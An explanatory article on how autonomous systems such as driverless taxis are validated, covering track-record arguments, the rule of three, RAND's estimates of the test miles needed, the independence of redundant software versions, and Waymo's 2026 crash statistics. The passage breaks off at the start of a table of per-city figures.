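# How autonomous systems are validated, and the limits of empirical testing for rare failures

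## What validation means and how trust by track record is argued

Validating an autonomous system means gathering evidence that it is fit for its intended use. An autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts without a human approving each action. The best-known example is a driverless taxi, which observes the street through cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), predicts what other road users will do, chooses a path, and steers and brakes to follow it. Engineers working on aircraft flight controls and nuclear reactor shutdown software were studying many of the same questions well before driverless taxis carried passengers.

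People often trust autonomous systems based on their track record, that is, how many times a system has failed over a known amount of operation. For example, if a taxi fleet has seldom crashed in years of driving, passengers expect that to continue. This reasoning usually works for common failures, but it is much harder to defend for rare failures, meaning harmful ones so infrequent that any feasible amount of testing will probably show few or none.

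### Failures, exposure and operating conditions

An assessor must define failure before counting failures. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) use "failure" to mean a crash, a death, a near miss or a disengagement (when a human takes over from the system), depending on what the assessor wants to know. Exposure is the amount of operation over which the assessor counts failures, measured in miles, hours or uses. The observed failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure.

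Suppose a taxi fleet has had 4 injury crashes in 2 million miles, an observed rate of 2 per million miles. If its average trip is 5 miles, it has made 400,000 trips, and the observed chance of an injury crash is 1 in 100,000 per trip. The two figures describe the same events but are modeled differently. Zhao and colleagues pair a rate per mile with a Poisson process, in which failures occur at random along a continuous stretch of driving, and a probability per trip with Bernoulli trials, in which each trip either fails or does not. In their simple forms, both models assume that the risk stays constant and that one failure does not make the next more likely.

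A system's failure rate can look too low if its exposure is measured in the wrong unit. *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes a software function that runs only during landing. Dividing its failures by total flight hours would understate its failure rate, because the function is idle for many of those hours. Similarly, the software that picks where a driverless taxi lets passengers out runs for only part of each trip, so the number of stops measures its exposure better than the number of miles.

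A rate also means little unless we know the conditions in which it was measured. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which designers intend a system to operate. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes its definition from the industry standard SAE J3016 and lists geography, time of day and the presence of certain road features among the possible restrictions. For example, a driverless taxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city at any hour, except in snow. The domain also separates driverless cars from driver assistance. Under the European Union's rules on assistance systems, only an automated driving system can, by definition, handle every situation reasonably expected in its domain without further input from a driver.

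Software failures can be described as rates even though a program given the same input in the same state normally does the same thing. *Evaluation of Software Dependability* (Littlewood, 1996) argues that probability is needed because engineers do not know which inputs would make the program fail or which inputs it will receive. If a taxi misread one particular arrangement of roadworks every time, its failure rate would still depend on how often it met that arrangement.

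### Verification and the missing specification

Verification is the narrower task of checking that a system meets its written specification. A driverless taxi can pass verification and still be unfit for the street. If its specification requires it to stop for people walking or cycling but doesn't cover someone kneeling in the road to fix a bicycle, software that fully meets the specification may still hit that person.

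*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes how verification and validation fit into one sequence under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Engineers list the hazards, set a safety goal for each, and refine the goals into functional, then technical, then hardware and software requirements. Verification checks each refinement against the previous specification. Testing then moves from small units of code up to the whole vehicle, where it is also used for validation.

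The sequence assumes that somebody can write down the complete requirements. For a component that learns from examples, this is often impossible. Salay and Czarnecki, following Spanfelner and colleagues, give the example of specifying how to recognise a pedestrian. People can recognise pedestrians, but no list of necessary and sufficient conditions captures the category, which is a large part of why developers train such components on labelled examples.

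Training examples cannot replace the missing specification, because a specification covers every possible input, even if there are infinitely many, while a training set covers only the cases it contains. Those cases may not be representative, and dangerous cases are often the rarest. A model's fit to its training examples also does not verify the model, because training is designed to produce that fit, within the limits of the model and the learning algorithm.

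Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of ISO 26262 this removes. They judged which of the standard's recommended software methods would still apply, giving double weight to the highly recommended ones. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods no longer applied, even if engineers could read the model's inner workings. With a specification but an unreadable model, 97% of the testing methods by weight still applied, but only 26% of the verification methods. A neural network that recognises pedestrians usually has both problems. These percentages depend on the two researchers' judgements of what applies, and standards bodies have since added guidance for such components. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) lists ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts ISO 26262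 to artificial intelligence. Such guidance covers how to argue that a component is safe, but it doesn't give engineers a complete definition of a pedestrian.

Some parts of the car are harder to validate than others. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes, suggests that some vision algorithms may be intrinsically unverifiable against the properties that matter for safety, whereas engineers can in principle formulate such properties for planning. For example, they could try to prove that the planner never chooses a path through space marked as occupied. That proof would protect a pedestrian only if the vision component had marked the pedestrian's space as occupied.

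Engineers rely heavily on testing to validate the parts that nobody can specify. They run the component, and then the whole car, through many situations, have people judge the results, and estimate how often it errs. The estimate describes the situations they sampled, and how well it applies to others depends on how they drew the sample.

### Evidence before and after release

Evidence about a driverless taxi comes in four broad kinds:

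- Tests before release: engineers drive the car through chosen situations on a closed track, and on public roads with a human ready to take over.
- Simulation: the driving software runs in a virtual world, where it can meet far more situations than a road fleet could.
- Operation after release: the operator counts failures while the taxi carries passengers with nobody at the wheel.
- Design analysis: engineers examine how the system works and argue from its construction to its behaviour.

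Regulators now ask for several kinds of evidence. A United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and real-world trials that the system at least matches a competent human driver, and must keep monitoring and reporting its performance after release. In a session report reproduced by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on safety management, in-service monitoring and the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The European Union also requires manufacturers' documentation as well as tests, citing the complexity of automated driving systems. One of the new UN texts, a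 draft regulation, has not yet been adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified member states of it on 30 July 2026, and it will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

Somebody has to judge the risk acceptable before the first passenger gets in, based only on tests, simulation and design analysis. Other facts emerge only in service, such as the real mix of trips, how passengers behave with no driver to talk to, and how other road users treat a car with an empty front seat. Supervised road tests come close to service conditions, but when the supervisor takes over, analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done next.

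This makes the argument from track record hard to make at release, when people most want its conclusion, because the long record has to come from the operation it would justify. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), demonstrating before routine operation that a vehicle type meets its safety goals is even harder than meeting them. The American company Waymo had by then driven more than 20 million autonomous miles and simulated more than 10 billion, while published estimates of the distance needed to demonstrate safety by driving alone range from millions to billions of miles. One response is to release in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues in which early deployment limits the risk and each stretch of safe operation supports a somewhat bolder prediction about the next.

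### The argument from track record

Written out in full, the reasoning that takes people from a good record to trust has four premises.

1. The system has operated long enough with few enough failures.
2. The conditions it has met so far fairly sample those it will meet, rare ones included.
3. Neither the system nor its surroundings will change in ways that matter.
4. The failures that people counted are the ones that matter.

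Therefore people can trust the system to continue as it has.

There is a different reason to doubt each premise. Premise 1 is open to statistical doubt, because a taxi that would kill someone once in 100 million miles on average has about a 99% chance of causing no deaths in its first million. Premise 2 depends on sampling, and years of driving in dry weather reveal little about driving on ice. Premise 3 can fail when conditions change, since after a software update or a move to a new city, the record may describe a different car or different streets. Premise 4 depends on what is measured, and a fleet with few crashes may still block ambulances without this appearing in any crash report.

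More driving directly addresses only the first of these doubts. It helps with sampling if the extra miles cover new conditions, but hardly at all if the fleet repeats the same routes. It can worsen the doubt about change, because as a record grows, more of it may come from software the operator has since replaced.

Premise 2 requires more than staying inside the operational design domain. The domain defines which conditions are allowed, but a failure rate also depends on how often each condition occurs. Zhao and colleagues call the distribution of these frequencies the operational profile. Two cities can fall within the same domain even if one has three times as many wet nights, and a taxi that fails more often on wet nights will have a different failure rate in each city. Littlewood concludes more generally that nobody can infer a program's reliability in one environment from its failures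 in another.

Premise 4 can fail even when the operator logs every failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that watches a car's driving software and allows each proposed manoeuvre or intervenes. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong: it intervenes needlessly twice and fails to intervene when it should have twice. A log that recorded only "four failures" would look the same if the monitor had missed four real dangers. They find that such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

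Civil aviation has a formal version of this argument. DO-178B, long the main guidance for approving airborne software, let manufacturers offer "product service history" as an alternative way of meeting some of its objectives. Ferrell and Ferrell's handbook lists six factors on which such a claim depends, and they correspond closely to the four premises. Actual error rates bear on premise 1, and the relevance of the past environment bears on premise 2. Control over software versions, the stability of the software and the effect of modifications bear on premise 3, and the effectiveness of problem reporting bears on premise 4. According to the handbook, long service counts as evidence only because the longer software runs, the more likely it is that every function it needs has been used.

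In two accidents described in the handbook, software with a sound record failed in a new setting while still doing what its original setting had required. The European rocket Ariane 5 reused software from Ariane 4, including an alignment function that served a launch sequence no longer in use. An error in that function led to the rocket destroying itself. The American Patriot defence system was designed to run for hours at a time against aircraft. When its operators kept it running for days against missiles, its clock drifted so far that it could no longer defend the site.

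Aviation's experience with the method has been discouraging. Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016), in *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience*, built step-by-step decision charts for judging whether a service record deserves credit under the successor guidance, DO-178C. Most paths that follow current practice end in discarding the record. Often the reason is that the manufacturer lacks the detail about past use, changes and faults that would show the record to be relevant, so a discarded record does not mean the software is dangerous.

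### What the conclusion can claim

"Trust" in the conclusion can mean two things. A regulator may trust a taxi to meet a stated failure rate, say fewer than one injury crash per million miles, in a given city with a given version of the software. A passenger may trust it without qualification, believing that it will not fail.

Littlewood argues that a claim of no design faults and a claim of a very low failure rate need different kinds of support. He might believe an engineer who says that a very simple system has no design faults, because the engineer can back this with a complete logical argument. He would not believe the same engineer who says that a complex system has a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, because the engineer is then conceding that faults may exist and claiming a rate too low for any feasible test to confirm. Civil aviation nevertheless requires this rate of flight-critical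 electronics.

The designers of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England first required that its software-based protection system fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. When it became clear how hard this would be to demonstrate, a new analysis of the whole plant showed that once in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hard-wired system backed up the software in most emergencies. Littlewood considers a more modest rate like this both achievable and, in principle, possible to validate.

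## How much failure-free operation can show

Engineers need about 3,000 test demands without a failure to show that a reactor protection system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, the rate Sizewell B's designers settled on. To show a rate of no more than once in 10,000, they need about 30,000. The number of failure-free demands needed is about three divided by the failure probability, a relationship statisticians call the rule of three.

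### The rule of three

Suppose that each demand, trip or mile has the same probability p of failure, and that one failure does not make another more or less likely. The system gets through a single trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, testers choose n so that a system with failure probability p would have at most a 5% chance of a clean run:

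(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so

n ≈ 3/p

Conversely, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. If the test were repeated many times, bounds computed this way would be at or above the true failure probability in 95% of the repetitions. This does not mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of having a failure probability below 3/n. Calculating that chance also requires a belief about the failure probability from before the test.

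*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile is a trial, p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and 3/p is about 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

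Human drivers average about 92 million miles per death. A fleet exactly as deadly would have a 37% chance of driving that far without a death, so that record is not enough to show that a fleet is at least as safe as human drivers. At 275 million miles, the chance falls to 5%.

The required distance also depends on how much confidence people want. At 50% confidence, which Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components, about 64 million miles would be enough, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would pass that test half the time. Reaching 99% confidence would take about 420 million miles.

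Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Ten thousand cars could cover the distance in less than seven weeks, but a company would have to put that many unproven cars on the road.

A test that allows no deaths also fails many fleets that are safer than human drivers. A fleet with half the human fatality rate would have a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Even a fleet with a tenth of the human rate would fail about a quarter of the time.

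### Deaths during the test, and comparisons with human drivers

Kalra and Paddock treat 275 million miles as a minimum, because they expect even good driverless cars to be involved in some deaths. If one person dies during the test, the fleet has to drive further to support the same claim. Let m be the number of deaths that a fleet with the human rate would expect over the test. The chance that such a fleet has no deaths is e^(−m), and the chance that it has exactly one is m × e^(−m). Testers therefore need

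e^(−m) × (1 + m) ≤ 0.05

which gives m of about 4.74, or 435 million miles. With two deaths, the distance rises to about 578 million.

If the fleet instead stops at 275 million miles with one death, its observed rate is 0.36 deaths per 100 million miles, a third of the human rate. This record is encouraging, but because the 95% upper bound on the fleet's true rate is 1.73, well above the human rate, it does not rule out that the fleet is more dangerous than human drivers.

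Testers also have to decide in advance how many deaths they will allow. Suppose a company plans to stop at 275 million miles if nobody has died, but after one death continues to 435 million and claims success if nobody else dies. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would then pass about 7.6% of the time rather than 5%, because it gets two chances.

Estimating the fatality rate takes much more driving than putting an upper bound on it. When the expected number of deaths is x, the actual count typically differs from x by about √x, so the relative error shrinks only as 1/√x. To estimate the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence, testers need 1.96/√x to equal 0.2, which gives about 96 deaths. At the human fatality rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. Estimating the rate to within 5% requires sixteen times as many deaths and miles.

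Proving a modest improvement is equally slow. Suppose a fleet's true fatality rate is 20% below the human rate, or 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would be expected to cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. The gap of 11 is just large enough to be statistically significant at the 5% level. But the fleet's actual count will be above 43 about half the time, so a test of this length has only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distance for a given power as

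n = λ₁ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human rate per mile, λ₁ is the fleet's, z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. This comes to more than 11 billion miles. If the improvement were only 5%, the fleet would need 215 billion.

Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for reported injuries and reported crashes, which are far more common:

| What the fleet must show with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
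|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Its rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Its rate is below the human rate, if the true rate is 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

A large improvement is much easier to prove than a small one. The formula above is unreliable for large improvements because it uses an approximation that needs about 30 or more expected failures. For a fleet with a tenth of the human fatality rate, it gives about 70 million miles, which can't be right when even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation shows that a fleet with a tenth of the human rate would have about a 92% chance of passing a 435-million-mile test that allows one death. Billions of miles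 are needed to prove that a fleet is slightly safer than human drivers, or to measure its fatality rate precisely.

Kalra and Paddock also assume that the rate for human drivers is known exactly, which makes their distances too short. One year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate, and that rate changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because car designs improved. Many injuries and crashes also go unreported. By one estimate that Kalra and Paddock cite, the official figures miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) concludes that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and need other methods as well.

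### The assumptions of constant rate and independent failures

All these figures assume that the failure rate is constant and that failures are independent. The constant rate is the less restrictive assumption. If a taxi is more dangerous at night than by day, the calculation still holds, provided the test has the same proportions of night and day driving as later service. The bound then applies to the average rate over that mixture, but it stops applying if the mixture changes or the operator installs new software.

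Independence is harder to defend for a fleet, because every car may run the same software. Suppose deaths come in groups of ten, because each faulty update kills ten people before the operator withdraws it. If the average is still 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fatal update occurs once in about 920 million miles. The fleet then has a 74% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, even though it is as deadly as human drivers. To bring that chance down to 5%, it would have to drive 2.75 billion miles. In general, the required distance grows in proportion to the size of the groups.

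### Failure rates of one in a billion per hour

Civil aviation requires a system to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why this is reasonable even for a single system. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft may have many systems that have to meet the requirement.

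The rule of three requires 3 billion failure-free hours to show this rate, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the system. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. They assumed a constant failure rate, so a system that just met the requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. If engineers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

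Engineers would also learn very little from one failure. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) describes a test to distinguish a system that averages 10 billion hours between failures from one that averages only 1 billion. The test allows a 5% chance of rejecting the good system and a 1% chance of accepting the bad one. It has to run until the third failure, which takes 342 years on average even with 10,000 copies of the system. If engineers stopped at the first failure and kept the same 5% limit, they would accept the bad system more than half the time.

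Engineers normally repair each fault they find during a test, so the failure rate should fall, and they use reliability growth models to try to extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied one of these models to an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after the removal of 23 bugs. But at ten inputs per second, finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

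Repairs bring diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini fitted a growth model to test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the system's total running time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

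Regulators have generally responded by not asking for statistical proof. Littlewood and Strigini quote the guidance for airliner software, which prescribes good development practice but sets no numerical limit on the probability of software errors, because the available methods could not establish one with enough confidence. They objected that regulators were demanding an extremely low failure rate and then certifying software by a method that could not show it. Industrial safety standards have a similar problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

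Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say their 1993 paper set no fixed limit on how reliable software can be shown to be, although engineers have sometimes cited it as proof of one, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The feasible amount of testing varies from system to system, and faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible. In those tests, the main doubt is often whether the test equipment and the program that checks each output can be trusted.

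### Predicting the next failure from a clean record

Passengers and regulators usually want to know how long a system will keep working, which a confidence bound does not directly tell them. Littlewood and Strigini answered this for an observer who knows almost nothing about the system beforehand. They represented ignorance by treating every possible failure rate λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's belief about λ has the density t₀ × e^(−λt₀), so low rates have become more plausible than high ones. A system with rate λ survives another t hours with probability e^(−λt). Averaging this over the observer's belief gives

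probability of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It has a 10% chance of running for another 9,000 hours and about a one in a million chance of running for another billion. To give it an even chance of running for another billion hours, an observer would need to have already seen it run for a billion hours without failing.

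This agrees with the rule of three. The same starting belief gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, which is also the confidence bound.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting belief is unrealistic, since engineers who have built a system carefully have some reason to expect it to be reliable. So they asked what an observer would have to believe before a failure-free 1,000-hour test to give the system a 50% chance of running without failure for a million hours afterwards. In one of their examples, the observer must already have put that chance at 46% before the test. The test added only four percentage points, so nearly all the confidence had to come from other sources.

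### Redundancy and the independence assumption

Engineers often try to avoid these enormous tests by building two redundant channels, each able to do the job alone, so that the system fails only if both fail together. Suppose they want to show that each channel fails no more than once in 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour). By the rule of three, this takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which 35 copies of a channel could complete in a year. If the two channels fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. The engineers would appear to have shown in a year what would take more than 3 million years of testing with a single copy of the complete system.

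Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the channels fail independently. Otherwise, the probability that both fail is the probability that channel A fails, multiplied by the probability that channel B fails in an hour when A has failed. If B fails in one out of every 100 such hours, the combined rate is 10⁻⁷, a thousand times worse than the engineers calculated. Butler and Finelli use the same figures to show how easily a test could miss this dependence. At a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a century of testing would probably contain no joint failure, so the engineers might conclude that the channels were independent. To show that joint failures are as rare as they need, they would have to test the pair together for as long as if they had never divided the problem.

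It can be reasonable to assume that physical breakdowns in the channels are independent, because engineers can give each channel its own housing and power supply and shield it from interference. These measures don't help if both channels contain the same design mistake. The proposed remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system chooses each output by a vote among the programs.

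Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated cases, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

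The programs were individually very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But they failed together far more often than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Butler and Finelli give the average failure rate as 0.0007 per input. If the programs had failed independently at that rate, the chance of eight failing on the same input even once in the whole experiment would have been less than one in a trillion. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

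Programmers can make the same mistakes without talking to each other. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem they had found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. But programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each of two programs has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each program fails on one input in 1,000, so independence would predict a joint failure on one in a million. But on a hard input, both fail with a probability of 1%, which makes the true rate one in 10,000. If θ is the chance that a program fails on a given input, then

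probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Assuming independent failures gives only the first term. The second term grows as difficulty varies more between inputs. In a driverless car, a camera system and a lidar system built by different companies could both struggle in heavy snow.

Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment", in a passage quoted on Ganssle's engineering blog. The programmers were students, most with only a few months of work experience. Better development methods might make joint failures rarer. But Butler and Finelli point out that no experiment of this kind could confirm independence at extremely low failure rates, because the joint failures would be too rare to observe. Experiments can refute the assumption of independence for moderately reliable programs, but applying it to more reliable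 ones is extrapolation.

Redundancy can still be worthwhile. Littlewood and Strigini report that in the experiments they reviewed, using several versions of a program improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. A second program can also detect trouble without outvoting the first. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turns the signals red whenever its two programs disagree. This protects trains when one program fails alone, but not when both make the same error.

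Cost used to discourage engineers from writing many versions of the same program. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with the method again now that language models can write programs cheaply. Producing more versions this way does not make their failures independent, particularly if the same model writes them all.

### Objections to the RAND calculation

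A critic writing on the website Driverless Future argues that Kalra and Paddock's figures rest on a statistical model that does not suit driverless cars. Some of his objections change the numbers without changing the conclusion much. For example, he points out that the RAND report counts deaths, although one crash can kill several people and the number killed depends on much besides the driver. Counting fatal crashes avoids this problem and fits the assumption of independence more closely. But fatal crashes are slightly rarer than deaths, so the correction lengthens the test, to 291 million miles by his calculation from 2015 figures.

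He also objects to measuring exposure in miles. Interstate highways account for about a quarter of American driving but only about 12% of fatal crashes, so their fatal crash rate per mile is about half the national average. A company could therefore improve its apparent record by testing on them. He suggests counting hours driven or intersections crossed. Kalra and Paddock's method would work with either unit, or with a separate human benchmark for each type of road. The benchmark for interstates would be half as high, which would double the distance required.

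Another objection is that the RAND calculation treats every mile as the same small risk, whereas crashes have causes that engineers can study. Driving straight along an empty road is easy, so it tests a car very little, but a car that swerves slightly out of its lane has revealed a defect even if it doesn't crash. Engineers can look for such errors in every mile, so they learn much more than they would from counting deaths, although evidence from near misses has its own problems.

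The randomness in the calculation can come from the situations the car meets rather than from the driver, as it does for a taxi that always misreads one arrangement of roadworks. But the objection is still right that a count of deaths ignores most of what engineers know about a car. This is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's view, since they claim only that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence, and they recommend supplementing it with simulation, scenario tests and mathematical analysis.

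The critic also rejects the assumption of a constant failure rate. When one car crashes, the developer can correct the software in every car or ground the whole fleet. The rate should therefore fall over time, and the early miles may make the fleet look less safe than it now is. This is true when repairs work, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to the harm it might do. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the changed software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. Unless the developer can show that the old record still applies, the count of failure-free miles starts again after each update.

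The critic's most important objection is that a car much better than people at avoiding minor crashes is probably also better at avoiding fatal ones, and minor crashes are common enough to measure. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it matches the human fatality rate, but only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries. If injuries reliably predicted deaths, a company could assess the risk of fatal crashes much sooner.

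Nobody knows the ratio of injuries to deaths for a new kind of driver. Human drivers cause about 71 reported injuries for every death. If a driverless fleet has the same ratio and 80% fewer injuries per mile, it also has 80% fewer deaths. But if it has one death for every 14 injuries, its fatality rate is no better than the human one. The critic accepts that the ratio will differ for driverless cars, but finds it hard to imagine a car that has few minor crashes and many fatal ones. Such a car might brake promptly for everything it recognises, and so avoid most collisions in city traffic, but occasionally fail to recognise a lorry lying across a motorway.

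This fleet would have to cause about five times as many deaths per injury as human drivers do to cancel out the benefit of its lower injury rate. Many engineers would consider that unlikely, particularly for a taxi that drives slowly in cities. If the fleet reduced injuries by only 20%, 1.25 times as many deaths per injury would be enough, and that is much harder to rule out. Less serious crashes are therefore good evidence about deaths when the reduction in injuries is large, but weak evidence when it is small.

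## What the driverless-car record of 2026 shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths. Waymo publishes the crash record for these miles and compares it with that of human drivers in the same five areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Per mile, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82% fewer with any reported injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed. The figures include crashes that were other people's fault.

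Waymo updates these figures every quarter and released this set in September. On 27 October, El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) still cited it as the latest and reported that the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. The previous release, which Waymo (2026) announced in June, covered 220 million miles and gave almost identical percentages.

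The number of crashes behind each percentage varies widely. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, an 82% reduction. This implies about 1,024 expected crashes for human drivers and about 183 actual crashes for Waymo. For serious crashes, the same arithmetic gives about 58 expected for human drivers and 3 for Waymo.

### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

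The benchmark comes from *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, a 2023 paper by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo researchers. The paper combines crashes from state police records with official estimates of how far people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison, so the results apply only to surface streets.

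The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles and had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A taxi fleet records a crash each time one of its cars is in one, so the second figure is the fair comparison. Using the first would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look almost twice as dangerous.

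Waymo then adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers crash 4 times per million miles in a city's centre and twice in its suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in each. The city's average is 3. But if a taxi fleet does 90% of its driving in the centre, the right benchmark is 3.8. Waymo does this calculation using small areas of the map, weighting the human crash rate in each by the miles its taxis drive there.

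The last step corrects for unreported crashes. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, but it requires Waymo to report every crash with an alleged injury. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate, in effect dividing it by 0.68. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction from 82% to 74%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious-injury or airbag crashes because it has no good estimate of how many go unreported. If some do, those two comparisons slightly understate Waymo's advantage.

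### The uncertainty in three serious crashes

Three is a small number, and the same fleet could easily have had one serious crash or six over the same distance. Suppose that a fleet like this one would average μ serious crashes per 271 million miles. The chance of seeing three or fewer is

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6)

The chance of seeing three or fewer crashes is 2.5% when the expected number, μ, is about 8.8, and the chance of seeing three or more is 2.5% when μ is about 0.6. The 95% confidence interval for μ therefore runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. Human drivers would be expected to have 58 crashes, so the interval corresponds to 1% to 15% of the human rate, or a reduction of 85% to 99%.

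Waymo plots its own interval as error bars on a chart. Its method also allows for chance variation in the number of human crashes, which the calculation above ignores. The omission should make little difference here, because the human data cover billions of miles. When Waymo tested this on an earlier set of airbag crashes, its interval hardly changed once the human drivers had covered more than 100 million miles.

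Chance matters much less for injury crashes of any severity. With 183 crashes, the interval for the 82% reduction is about 79% to 85%.

Neither interval accounts for errors in the counts or the benchmark. Waymo uses police reports to confirm that an injury was serious, and marks a crash as unknown if it can't obtain the report before publication. If it had missed two serious crashes in this way, the reduction would be 91% rather than 95%, with an interval of 80% to 97%. The calculation also assumes that crashes are independent and occur at a constant rate, but the cars share software, and Waymo pools miles driven with successive versions of it.

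The figures for single cities are weaker still:

| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
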